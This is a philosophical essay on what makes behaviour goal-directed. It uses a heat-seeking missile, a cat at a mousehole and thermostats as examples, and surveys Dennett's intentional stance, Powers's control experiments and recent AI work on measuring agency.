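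An obvious remedy is to look at other flights. If missiles of this model usually hit, then this one was doing what they do, even though it failed. That leaves out goals that nothing of the kind ever reaches. The philosopher Israel Scheffler's example was a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. Its behaviour is directed at catching a mouse, but there may be no mouse to catch. (Scheffler also asked why the goal should be a mouse and not a bird, a problem that returns in asking what the missile is aiming at.)

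The better remedy is to define goal-directedness using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if the facts had been different. The cat was trying to catch a mouse because, if a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it if it ran, and caught it. The missile's flight was directed at the aircraft because, if the aircraft had been slower, the missile would have corrected for any swerves and hit it. Sommerhoff had already used counterfactuals in his definitions, and Tugby agrees that they are this approach's best chance.

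Tugby then argues that they face the same problems philosophers have met in defining dispositions. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. For a long time the natural definition was that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. In the 1990s, philosophers produced a series of counterexamples to such definitions, and he shows that critics of Nagel and Braithwaite had found very similar ones earlier.

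C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a machine that cuts the power as soon as anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if someone touched it. Martin called such a device a fink. In Tugby's version for goals, the cat's owner would put down some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat was waiting for a mouse, although it would not have caught one. A similar case for the missile would be an aircraft with a laser that destroys the seeker as soon as the missile gets close. The missile is homing on the aircraft but would not hit it.

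David Lewis proposed repairing the account of dispositions by considering only what would happen if the object kept the internal properties that underlie the disposition. The missile would hit if its seeker stayed intact, so the laser is no longer a counterexample.

It doesn't cover antidotes, which stop the result while leaving the object unchanged. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent it by absorbing the radiation. Similarly, a missile in perfect condition would miss every time if the aircraft always escaped into cloud that blocked the infrared radiation.

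Lewis described a case with the opposite fault. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes an annoying noise when struck, and a man who hates the noise would come and tear it apart. The dish would break if struck, but not because it is fragile. Philosophers call this mimicry. Tugby's parallel example for goals is a bird of prey that systematically wounds its victims without killing them. A definition based on what the bird would do implies that its goal is to wound, when its goal is to kill.

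Adding the condition that nothing gets in the way does not solve the problem of excluding all such cases. It is impossible to list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is just whatever prevents the outcome, the definition becomes empty. Even a brick falling from a roof would then meet it, because the brick would hit the postman if nothing prevented it.

This dilemma is serious for a general definition that has to cover cats, kidneys and missiles, but it seems less serious for any one model of missile. Engineers can state the conditions under which the missile works (clear air, a working seeker, an aircraft within a certain distance and below a certain speed) without mentioning hits, and then ask how often it would hit under those conditions. This resembles a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, which Tugby calls one of the more promising, that a thing has a disposition if it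 would show the relevant response in a suitable proportion of cases. A missile that would hit in nine cases out of ten is directed at hitting, even on the flight that misses. Tugby notes that this proposal faces objections too, including a worry that it becomes trivial, but for the missile, at least, an imperfect definition can still give an informative answer.

The missile with k = 2.5 is a harder case. Unless it starts with almost no error, it swings ever more widely and misses, even in perfect weather. One could accept that its behaviour isn't directed at a hit, and that only its designers had that goal. That answer doesn't work for the patient with the spilling glass, who behaves in much the same way but certainly has the goal of drinking, because he wants the water. The behavioural definitions can't appeal to that desire, because they try to define goals without referring to purposes.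 They are therefore weakest where a person's goal depends on a desire and not on any tendency to succeed.

### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby draws a different lesson from the counterexamples. Many philosophers stopped trying to define dispositions by counterfactuals and came to regard them as real, irreducible properties, called powers. On this view, a glass would break if struck because it is fragile, not the other way round. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may also be a power, one that belongs to complex systems and shows itself in plastic and persistent behaviour. A power is directed at its result whether or not the result occurs, so this view can account for a missile that misses. The missile had the power to home on the aircraft, but something stopped it from succeeding.

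Powers theorists disagree about what this directedness is. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. Others treat it as a relation between properties, and Nick Kroll treats it as a basic state of being directed at an end. Tugby describes these views without choosing between them, and he doesn't claim to have proved that a definition by counterfactuals is impossible.

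A theory of irreducible powers takes directedness towards an outcome as given, whereas Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel wanted to explain what it consists in. The theory also has to specify how plastic and persistent a power must be to count as goal-directed. Tugby concedes that if the standard is low, most or even all powers might qualify. The marble would then count as goal-directed again. For a missile, the seeker, circuit and fins already explain why it would hit under some conditions and miss under others. Tugby can accept this, because he allows that simpler powers of the parts may underlie the power of the whole. But it is then hard to see what the additional power helps anyone to predict about a missile.

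### What behaviour leaves undecided

These disputes give little reason to doubt that a homing missile's behaviour is goal-directed. The missile reaches aircraft from many directions and corrects for swerves within limits that engineers can calculate, and it does so through a link between seeker and fins that could have been different. The objections concern whether one definition can cover every case, but a concept can have clear instances without a perfect definition.

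Okasha gives the main reason for hesitation, which is that people often pursue a goal only briefly or give it up at the first difficulty, so persistence can't be what makes human behaviour purposive. He thinks that if goal-directed processes form a real kind at all, the best candidate for a feature they share is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. By that standard, a simple missile would not have hitting its target as a goal, because nothing in its steering circuit represents a hit. Tugby mentions the same idea but objects that many simple systems seem goal-directed without having such inner states. The two agree about what simple systems do but disagree about whether that is enough for a goal.

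Accepting the thinner, behavioural sense of purpose does not commit anyone to a claim about desire. The method of the 1943 paper deliberately leaves out the inside of the object, where a desire would have to be. Rosenblueth and Wiener's two cars can follow the same man along the same road, swerve when he swerves and hit him at the same corner, and a description of their paths will not show whether anyone in either car wanted to hit him.

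## What a heat-seeking missile is aiming at

A pilot chased by a heat-seeking missile releases a flare, a decoy that burns for a few seconds and emits more infrared radiation than her engines do, and turns away. A simple seeker stays pointed at the stronger source, so the missile follows the flare and the pilot escapes. The missile corrects for the flare's fall just as it would for the aircraft's swerves, so its behaviour is goal-directed throughout. Whether following the flare is a mistake depends on whether the missile's goal is to hit the aircraft or the strongest infrared source.

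There are at least four candidates. When the missile hits an enemy aircraft, it achieves all of them together, but other flights separate them:

| Possible goal | The missile follows a flare | It hits a friendly aircraft | It stays on course behind an aircraft that outruns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy aircraft | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Any aircraft | Failure | Success | Failure |
| The hottest source in view | Success | Success | Failure |
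| A line of sight that does not turn | Success | Success | Success |

### The cat and the cream

Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole raises the same difficulty. The cat's goal seems to be a mouse because it would chase one that came out. But according to Tugby, Scheffler noted that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared. By the same reasoning, cream is also a goal of its crouching, even though the cat is waiting for a mouse. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

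Suppose engineers had a complete catalogue of the missile's possible flights, with its path for every arrangement of aircraft, flares, clouds and sun. One entry would show the missile hitting the aircraft when the pilot releases no flare, and another would show it following the flare when she does. Nothing in the catalogue would mark the first as a success and the second as a mistake. Watching more flights wouldn't help, because the catalogue already includes them all.

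It is in one way harder to tell what a missile is aiming at than what a cat is after. A cat pounces on a mouse but laps up cream, and its internal state is probably different when it has just smelled a mouse than when it expects cream. A simple heat-seeking missile steers toward a flare just as it does toward an engine, and its steering circuit works the same way in both cases.

If a thing's goal is whatever description fits every entry in the catalogue, such as "the hottest source in view", then nothing can ever pursue the wrong object. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet, for example, must have had "flies or pellets" as its goal all along. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. To say that the flare fooled the missile, one needs a reason to leave flares out of the description of its goal.

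### Disturbing one quantity at a time

The engineer William Powers proposed an experimental way to find out what a system is doing in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978). He argued that control systems control what they sense, and vary their actions as much as necessary to do so. For example, a driver who keeps the speedometer at 65 miles per hour presses the pedal harder when going uphill. An experimenter can guess which quantity a system controls, disturb it, and check whether the system acts to cancel the disturbance.

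In one of Powers's experiments, a person watched four short bars on a screen while a computer pushed each of them up and down at random. A single handle moved all four bars, two in the opposite direction to the others. The person chose one bar and held it as steady as possible. Powers could identify it by comparing how much each bar moved with how much it would have moved if the handle and the random pushes had been unrelated. He expressed the result as a stability factor, which is zero for a quantity nobody controls and negative for one somebody keeps steady. A controlled bar typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored close to zero over ten minutes. As a last check, he covered bars with cardboard, and the person lost control only when he covered the chosen one.

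*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a book chapter on Powers's theory, applies the test to Mr Smith, who is walking down the street. He is getting exercise and wearing out his shoes, and he may be on his way to buy a newspaper. If he accepts a lift, he probably isn't walking for the exercise. If he hears that the corner shop has run out of newspapers but a machine behind him still has some, and he turns round, that is evidence that he was going to buy one.

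The four candidates for the missile's goal require different disturbances:

- **The enemy aircraft.** Let a friendly aircraft with hotter engines cross in front of the enemy one. The missile follows the friendly aircraft and does nothing to stop the enemy from getting away.
- **Any aircraft.** The flare already provides this disturbance. The aircraft gets away, and the missile does nothing about it.
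- **The hottest source in view.** If the source moves sideways, the missile turns after it, so this candidate seems to pass. But suppose that the window over the seeker bends the incoming radiation by a slowly growing angle. The missile is on a perfect collision course, yet its seeker swivels as if the source were drifting to the left. The missile turns left, which cancels the apparent drift and takes it off the collision course.
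- **A line of sight that does not turn.** With the same faulty window, the real line from the missile to the source starts to turn, and the missile doesn't correct this. It keeps steady only the direction that its seeker registers.

The test therefore favours the quantity nearest the sensor. By this standard, the missile that followed the flare worked correctly. A missile could still fail to control that quantity, for example if the source swerved too hard for the fins to keep up. This description is also the most useful one for the pilot, who would have no reason to release a flare if she knew only that the missile's designers meant it to hit aircraft.

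Powers explains why the people who use such machines tend to describe them differently. They want some effect in the world, and can get it only if the machine's input depends on that effect alone. Heat is a useful input for a missile because few things in the sky give off as much of it as an aircraft engine. The designers of a simple seeker failed to exclude the effect of flares on its input. Powers calls effects that never return to a system's input "irrelevant side effects". For the missile, these include the destruction of the aircraft, much as worn-out shoes are a side effect of Mr Smith's walk.

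Mr Smith also acts on how things seem to him, as Powers thought living things generally do. If someone lies to him about the newspapers, he turns round just as he would if the story were true. So the test does not show that people differ from missiles in having goals in the outside world.

### What the seeker is for

A system can be mistaken only if it fails to meet some standard. One possible standard is what its parts are for. A fuel gauge that shows a full tank when the tank contains water is wrong. Its float responds to water much as it does to petrol, but its makers installed it to show how much fuel there is.

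"Misrepresentation" (1986), by the philosopher Fred Dretske, develops a theory of this kind. On his view, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. His best-known example is a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets line it up with the earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards, so it swims away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill it. A bar magnet can make it swim up into that water instead.

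The bacterium's magnets misrepresented where the water without oxygen was if their function is to indicate its location, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, they worked correctly and the bacterium was unlucky. Dretske thought that the bacterium's need for safe water couldn't settle which function they have, because it meets that need by following the field. Similarly, the missile reaches aircraft by following heat, so one can say either that its seeker misrepresented the flare as an aircraft or that it correctly indicated a strong source of heat.

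Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, thinks history can settle the matter. Roughly, a thing's proper function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them. To work out what a signal represents, she looks at the parts that use it and asks what had to be true for them to succeed in the past. Swimming along the magnetic field helped earlier bacteria survive only because it led to oxygen-free water. On her account, the signal therefore represents oxygen-free water, and the bar magnet causes an error.

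The missile's fins use the seeker's signal to steer. Engineers kept the design, and factories copied it, because turning towards heat led missiles to aircraft. Turning towards flares was not a reason to keep the design, so a missile that follows a flare has made an error.

This approach can also help separate the first two candidates. A simple seeker cannot distinguish a friendly aircraft from an enemy one, so its designers left that job to the pilot who fires the missile. If the pilot mistakenly targets a friendly aircraft and the missile hits it, the error is the pilot's, and the seeker has done what it is for. The seeker is therefore only for finding aircraft, though the weapon as a whole may be for destroying enemy ones.

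However, the standard depends on facts outside how the missile currently works. An air force might keep some missiles of the same model for practice and fire them at flares on purpose. A practice missile that followed a flare would have succeeded, even if its parts were in the same condition as those of the missile that the pilot escaped. Tugby notes that, for theorists like Nagel, a system could be goal-directed even if it came about by accident. A missile that formed by chance from scrap metal would follow flares as reliably as any other, but on Dretske's and Millikan's theories it couldn't be mistaken, because it would have no function to fail at. History and design can therefore explain why following the flare counts as an error without settling whether they give the missile a goal of its own.

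### More than one route to the target

Engineers try to make seekers that don't follow flares. In *New counter-countermeasure algorithm for two-color infrared seekers*, Oh, Doo and colleagues (2000) describe a method that tells a target from a flare by the ratio of its radiation in two infrared bands. They note that most methods for resisting flares compare bands in some way. A missile with such a seeker can ignore a hotter source that has the wrong ratio, so it isn't simply aiming at the hottest source in view. But one can still describe its goal in terms close to the sensor, as a source with the right ratio. Flare designers have responded with decoys whose radiation is closer to that of an engine.

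Some seekers also check how a source moves or how large it appears. Dretske suggested in the same essay that it is harder to describe what a system detects in terms of one signal if the system has several independent ways of detecting the same thing.

Suppose a drone follows trucks by four signs: heat, shape, motion and position on a road. It follows any object that shows at least three. If the driver stops, the truck still shows heat, shape and position. If he drives into a field, it still shows heat, shape and motion. The drone follows an object in five of the sixteen possible combinations of signs. The description "it seeks heat" is wrong about four combinations in which the drone ignores a hot object and one in which it follows a cold object.

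Powers's test would also give a different result for this drone. If someone disturbs only the heat, the drone keeps correcting its course towards the truck, so it can't be controlling the direction of the heat. Similarly, Powers found that people could keep two of the four bars level with each other, or three in a straight line, while every bar drifted up and down. A system can therefore control a relation between the things it senses, and the test can identify something more distant than a single signal.

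A critic could say that the drone's goal is still only "something with at least three of the four signs", since it would follow an inflatable truck that someone had heated and towed along a road. Dretske answered this kind of objection by arguing that, if a creature can keep learning new signs of the same thing, no fixed list of signs will describe what it detects. His answer doesn't apply to this drone, because engineers trained its software before launch and its list of signs stays fixed in flight. It makes more sense to say that this drone is aiming at a truck than that a simple missile is aiming at an aircraft, but the difference is one of degree.

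### Whether people's desires are any more definite

Several descriptions fit the missile's goal, but this does not show that it has none, because we should not expect a missile's goal to be more definite than a person's. Suppose that Nora wants tea, and someone gives her a perfect imitation that contains no tea leaves. She drinks it and is content. She may never have thought about whether she wanted tea or just a hot drink that tastes like tea, and it is possible that nothing about her settles it. Asking her may not help, since *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out that people can conceal their motives or be unaware of them.

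The comparison holds when a person has never had to distinguish between two descriptions of what she wants. But the uncertainty about Nora's desire is limited. She wants more than to see something that looks like tea, because if she reached for a cup and found it was a photograph, she would go back to the kettle. And if she learned that her drink was an imitation, she could make her desire more definite by deciding whether that mattered to her.

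A simple missile has no comparable way to detect that it has followed the wrong object. If the flare burned out while the aircraft was still in view, the missile might turn back towards it, but only because the aircraft was now the hottest object its seeker could detect.

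## Treating a machine as if it had beliefs and desires

A pilot with a missile behind her can predict it quite well without knowing anything about its circuits. She supposes that it wants to hit her and can tell where she is, and asks what something like that would do next. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance, and compared it with two others. Suppose that the aircraft swerves left. Each stance yields a prediction of the missile's next turn:

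- **Physical stance.** The observer starts from the laws of physics and the state of every part. Infrared radiation reaches the detector from a new angle, a current changes, a motor moves the fins, and the air pushes the nose to the left. The calculation needs no idea of what any part is for.
- **Design stance.** The observer assumes that the missile works as its engineers intended. The seeker measures how fast the line of sight is turning, and proportional navigation gives the size of the turn. It doesn't matter what the circuit is made of.
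- **Intentional stance.** The observer credits the missile with a desire to hit the aircraft, a belief that the aircraft is moving left, and enough rationality to act on both. So it will turn left.

Predictions from each stance fail in different circumstances. If a wire to the fins has broken, only someone who takes the physical stance will correctly predict that the missile will keep flying straight. If the pilot releases a flare, someone who takes the intentional stance has to add that the missile now mistakes the flare for the aircraft.

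Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes two opposing views of belief. On one, whether a person has a certain belief is an objective fact about what is inside her, like whether she has a virus. On the other, it is partly a matter of interpretation, like whether she has style or talent. Dennett tried to combine the two. He thought that whether the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behavior is an objective fact, but that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. If he is right, someone who agrees that the stance reliably predicts a missile's behavior cannot sensibly go on to ask whether the missile really wants anything.

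Dennett added a restriction to the intentional stance because it also "works" for a lectern. If we credit a lectern with a desire to stay where it is, we can correctly predict that it will stay there. This doesn't count, because we could already predict that without crediting the lectern with a desire.

A remotely piloted drone is a harder case. We can predict it very well by supposing that it wants to follow a truck and believes the truck has turned left, but the belief and the desire are the pilot's. Dennett's best answer is probably that the intentional stance applies to the drone and pilot together. That seems right, but we know it only because we know where the control signals come from. Someone watching from the ground who didn't know about the radio link would have no reason to include a pilot.

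### The dispute about thermostats

Orseau, McGill and Legg note in *Agents and Devices* (2018) that Dennett's simplest example of an artifact that can sustain the intentional stance is the thermostat. The computer scientist John McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). In his account, a thermostat has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about anything else, including whether the heating is on or what it believes.

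McCarthy distinguished whether ascribing beliefs and desires to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but unnecessary, because people understand thermostats well without it. It becomes useful with machines whose workings people don't fully know.

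In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against attributing beliefs to thermostats. Beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and he thought none of these descriptions could apply to a thermostat's states. He also argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives thermostats beliefs is no longer a theory of the mind. Searle thought that people who say a thermostat "perceives" the temperature are extending to the tool their own purposes in using it.

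Searle's list of the varieties of belief proves less than it seems to, because an animal might have simple beliefs without having superstitious ones. His second argument is stronger. If thermostats have beliefs, then perhaps cisterns and livers do too, and having beliefs no longer distinguishes creatures with minds from anything else. McCarthy could reply that having very few beliefs is still different from having many. But that reply assumes that the thermostat has at least one belief, which Searle denied.

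Dennett replied by imagining an improved thermostat. An ordinary one is so loosely connected to the room that it could be attached to a float in a water tank and control the water level without any internal change. "It believes the room is too cold" is therefore only one of many equally good interpretations. If engineers add other ways of detecting cold, such as a camera that shows people shivering, and other ways of dealing with it, fewer interpretations fit. Eventually the only plausible one is about the temperature of this room. Dennett thought no particular addition turned a mere switch into a believer. By this measure, the drone that recognises trucks by four independent signs is closer to being a believer than a simple heat-seeking missile is.

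This explains why thermostats seem poor candidates for having beliefs and desires, without supposing that they lack a special inner ingredient. It wouldn't persuade Searle, who could say that ten sensors have no more understanding than one. Bennett takes a position between the two in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He attributes beliefs and desires only where no single mechanical explanation covers the same behaviour, which rules out the thermostat but not an animal that seeks food in many ways.

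### Two explanations of the same turn

Someone who predicts from the intentional stance that the missile will turn left has not yet said how sharply, whereas the engineer can give a number. The intentional stance can give the same number if we suppose that the missile wants to hit the aircraft with as little effort as possible, so the number doesn't show that the engineer's description is better.

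Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques*, show how. They look for the sideways acceleration, at each moment of the flight, that reduces the miss to zero while keeping the control effort as small as possible. Control effort here is the square of the acceleration, added up over the flight. They assume that both speeds are constant, that the aircraft doesn't manoeuvre, that the missile responds instantly and that it is already close to a collision course. The solution is:

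acceleration = 3 × predicted miss ÷ (time left)²

The predicted miss is the distance by which the missile would miss if neither it nor the aircraft turned again. Under the same assumptions, the turning rate of the line of sight equals the predicted miss divided by the closing speed and by the square of the time left. Substituting this gives:

acceleration = 3 × closing speed × turning rate of the line of sight

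This is proportional navigation with N = 3. It keeps the total squared acceleration low by turning harder early on, because an early turn has longer to shift the missile's path and so achieves more than a late turn of the same size. Doing all the turning at once would raise the total, because squaring gives large accelerations extra weight. The best compromise is an acceleration that shrinks in proportion to the time left.

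Suppose that a missile is two seconds from the aircraft and on course to miss it by 30 metres. Under these assumptions, it will hit with any of the following values of N, but at different costs:

| N | Acceleration at first (m/s²) | What happens to it | Control effort (m²/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | Stays the same | 450 |
| 3 | 22.5 | Falls steadily to zero | 337.5 |
| 4 | 30 | Falls quickly, then more slowly, to zero | 360 |

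When N = 3, "it turns in proportion to the angle's rate of change" and "it hits the target with the least steering effort" predict exactly the same turns, and both are short. The missile is therefore a borderline case for the intentional stance, which works but adds nothing to what the engineer already knows. *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, explains that people adopt the stance because it enables the right predictions and no other stance would work so well. That holds when they apply it to other people, but the design stance works equally well for this missile.

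The two descriptions stop agreeing when the assumptions fail. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Nonlinear Optimal Guidance for Intercepting Moving Targets*, point out that proportional navigation may not be the rule that takes the least effort when the missile is far from a collision course. It also wastes effort against an aircraft that holds a hard turn. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a missile with N = 3 then starts with no sideways acceleration and ends with three times the aircraft's. A rule that also took the aircraft's acceleration into account would start at one and a half times the aircraft's and decrease to zero. It would take only a quarter of the total effort, so if the first missile's goal is to save effort, it pursues that goal poorly.

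A defender of the intentional stance can repair the prediction by crediting the missile with a belief that the aircraft is about to stop turning. Given that belief, the missile's actual course is at every moment the most efficient way to hit the aircraft. However, the belief is false throughout the flight, and it never changes, no matter how long the aircraft keeps turning. We normally hesitate to call something a belief if no evidence could change it.

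The beliefs are also hard to determine. In the same simplified equations, N = 4 is the best rule for a missile that expects the aircraft to fly straight, if later turns are penalized more than earlier ones. It is also the best rule for a missile that expects the aircraft to dodge as cleverly as possible, if turning is penalized four times as heavily for the aircraft as for the missile. The missile makes the same turns in both cases, so its turns alone don't show which of the two it expects.

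### Calculating which description is better

Orseau and colleagues calculate whether a system is better described as a device or as an agent. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a function that it optimises, such as how quickly it reaches a goal. An observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of description, and divides each half among many specific hypotheses. In the general version of the method, a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down has a starting weight of 2 to the power −L, so each extra bit halves it. The observer then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of each observed action under that hypothesis.

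An invented example shows how brevity trades off against accuracy. Suppose that there are only two hypotheses about a certain missile. The device description predicts each turn with probability 0.90. The agent description predicts each turn with probability 0.95, but it is 5 bits longer, so it starts at odds of 1 to 32. Every turn that goes as predicted multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.056. The number of turns needed to make up the difference is:

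log 32 ÷ log(0.95 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 64.1

The agent description therefore becomes as probable as the device description after about 65 turns, if they all go as predicted. Each unexpected turn halves the odds in favor of the agent description, because such a turn has a probability of 0.05 under that description and 0.10 under the device description. If one turn in twenty is unexpected, the two descriptions become equally probable after about 200 turns.

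As long as the simplifying assumptions hold, the goal description and the fixed-strategy description of the N = 3 missile give every turn the same probability. Observing more flights therefore doesn't change the odds between them. The odds depend only on the lengths of the two descriptions, and it isn't clear which is shorter. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" for the same reason.

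They tested the method in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moved one cell at a time along paths that the experimenters chose. The device descriptions could use only what was in the cell directly ahead and the triangle's last move. The agent descriptions assumed that the triangle knew the map and was heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. (These tests gave the four goals equal weight instead of weighting them by length.) Converted into odds, the results were:

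| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | At least tens of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Agent | Hundreds of trillions to 1 |
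| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon favours the agent description more than the direct journey to the magenta balloon does, because it was harder and provided more evidence. The triangle that changed its destination counted as an agent only because the agent descriptions allowed goals to change. Otherwise, the evidence would have strongly favoured the device description.

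These results depend on which goals and devices were included in the comparison. "It wants to avoid walls" was not on the list of goals, so it could not be used to explain the triangle that turned at walls. The devices were also limited, because they couldn't detect a balloon until it was in the next cell. A missile's seeker detects the direction of a distant target, so a fair test would let a device description of the missile use that direction. The triangle's run to the magenta balloon is therefore weak evidence that such a test would classify a homing missile as an agent.

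In the general method, anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by writing the planning procedure into the rule. This adds a fixed number of bits, so the device description can be less probable than the agent description by at most a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising hypotheses that take a long time to compute, which weakens this effect.

They also give a reason to think that a machine that only reacts can be an agent. AlphaGo contains a network that plays go well by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal about its play. On their approach, the network is therefore a better candidate for the intentional stance than a missile, though both only react.

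### Giving goal-directedness a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea, but it gives a system a score instead of the odds that it is an agent. An observer picks an outcome that the system might be pursuing and models how something pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, from perfect to hopeless. Each model uses the most random behaviour consistent with its level of competence, so that it assumes as little else as possible. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness because entropy is the measure of randomness, is how much better the best model predicts the system's actions than pure guessing does.

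Their first example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model is one that also chooses the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, its average score for predicting the mouse is:

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing scores log ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of zero.

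A simplified missile that always turned towards a hot spot on its left or right would score 0.69 for each turn, and a missile with crossed wires that always turned away would get the same score. The score measures how unlikely it is that a system would do so well or so badly by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make it negative for systems that do worse than chance.

They also tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff and a gusty wind. The score fell as they made the moves more random. It also fell as they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, a missile that hits a small, fast aircraft provides stronger evidence of trying than one that hits the ground.

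The result depends heavily on which outcome the observer picks. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "outcome" is just its own actions and the observer allows sufficiently elaborate goals. The measure also cannot show that a missile's real goal is to destroy the aircraft. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a more distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome. If a missile can destroy the aircraft only by reaching it, its score for reaching the aircraft cannot be lower than its score for destroying it.

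### Whether goals depend on the observer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that choices like these are unavoidable. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a choice by the observer. An observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. A missile under proportional navigation adapts if any change in its turns counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing how it responds to the same input. Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame.

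Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". They argue that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. In one of their examples, a mouse searches for cheese in a grid that contains none. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so searching and wandering get the same score. A missile fired at an aircraft that is out of reach would also score zero for the goal of hitting it, even though its seeker and fins work just as they do on a successful flight.

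Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure treats the rest of the world as if it didn't respond to the system. Real mice compete for cheese, and each one's best move depends on what the others will do. This matters for missiles because a missile and the pilot it is chasing each turn in response to the other. Some models include both sides, but Rajcic and Søgaard say these quickly become too large to compute.

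Looking inside a system does not always remove the observer's choice of how to describe it. An engineer who knows every part of a missile can still describe it as reacting to an angle or as saving effort. In AI research, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train a program to recognise signs of goal-directedness, in one experiment from a language model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another program, given the networks' internal numbers, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. That result may reflect the particular test more than a general fact about goals.

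These arguments show that no measurement settles the matter without prior choices, but that doesn't make the answer arbitrary. A car's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the road or to another car, but once that is chosen, the speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, two observers who agree on a boundary, an outcome and a range of flights will calculate the same score for a missile. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet precisely defined a frame. Nobody can therefore say which conclusions about a missile would hold in all reasonable frames.

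### Patterns that are really there

Dennett argued that beliefs and desires don't exist only in the eye of the beholder. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of their particles. A man tells his wife over the telephone that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Someone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but they would miss something real, because they wouldn't understand why it would still have happened if the usual road had been closed. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett as saying that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs and desires absorb such disturbances "with great vigor".

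Dennett made the idea more exact in *Real Patterns* (1991). Data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item, even if the description gets some items wrong. People may need a particular stance to notice the pattern, but it would be there even if nobody looked. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there might be no further fact about which observer was right.

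The missile's flights contain a real pattern in this sense. A list of its positions in a thousand flights would fill many volumes, and "it homes on heat" replaces most of them. But the steering rule shortens the list just as much without mentioning a desire. Nora, the woman who wants tea, is different because no short rule about what she sees and how she moves could replace "she wants tea". Dennett's argument therefore supports the claim that homing is real, but not that it is a desire.

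It also leaves him with a difficulty about whose predictions count. The pilot gains a great deal by treating the missile as wanting to hit her, and the engineer gains nothing. If desires depended on what each of them knew, the missile would have one relative to the pilot but not relative to the engineer, which is hard to accept. Dennett can avoid this by considering the best descriptions anyone could give, but then the two descriptions of the missile are about equally good. Watching more ordinary flights won't show which is better. It might help to change the effect of a left turn and see whether the missile still turns left.

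## Testing whether behaviour depends on its outcome

A woman presses a lift button because she has a meeting on the fifth floor. If she learns that the lift is broken, she will take the stairs, and if she learns that the meeting has moved to the ground floor, she will stay where she is. If she knew either fact and kept pressing the button, she would not be doing it to get to her meeting.

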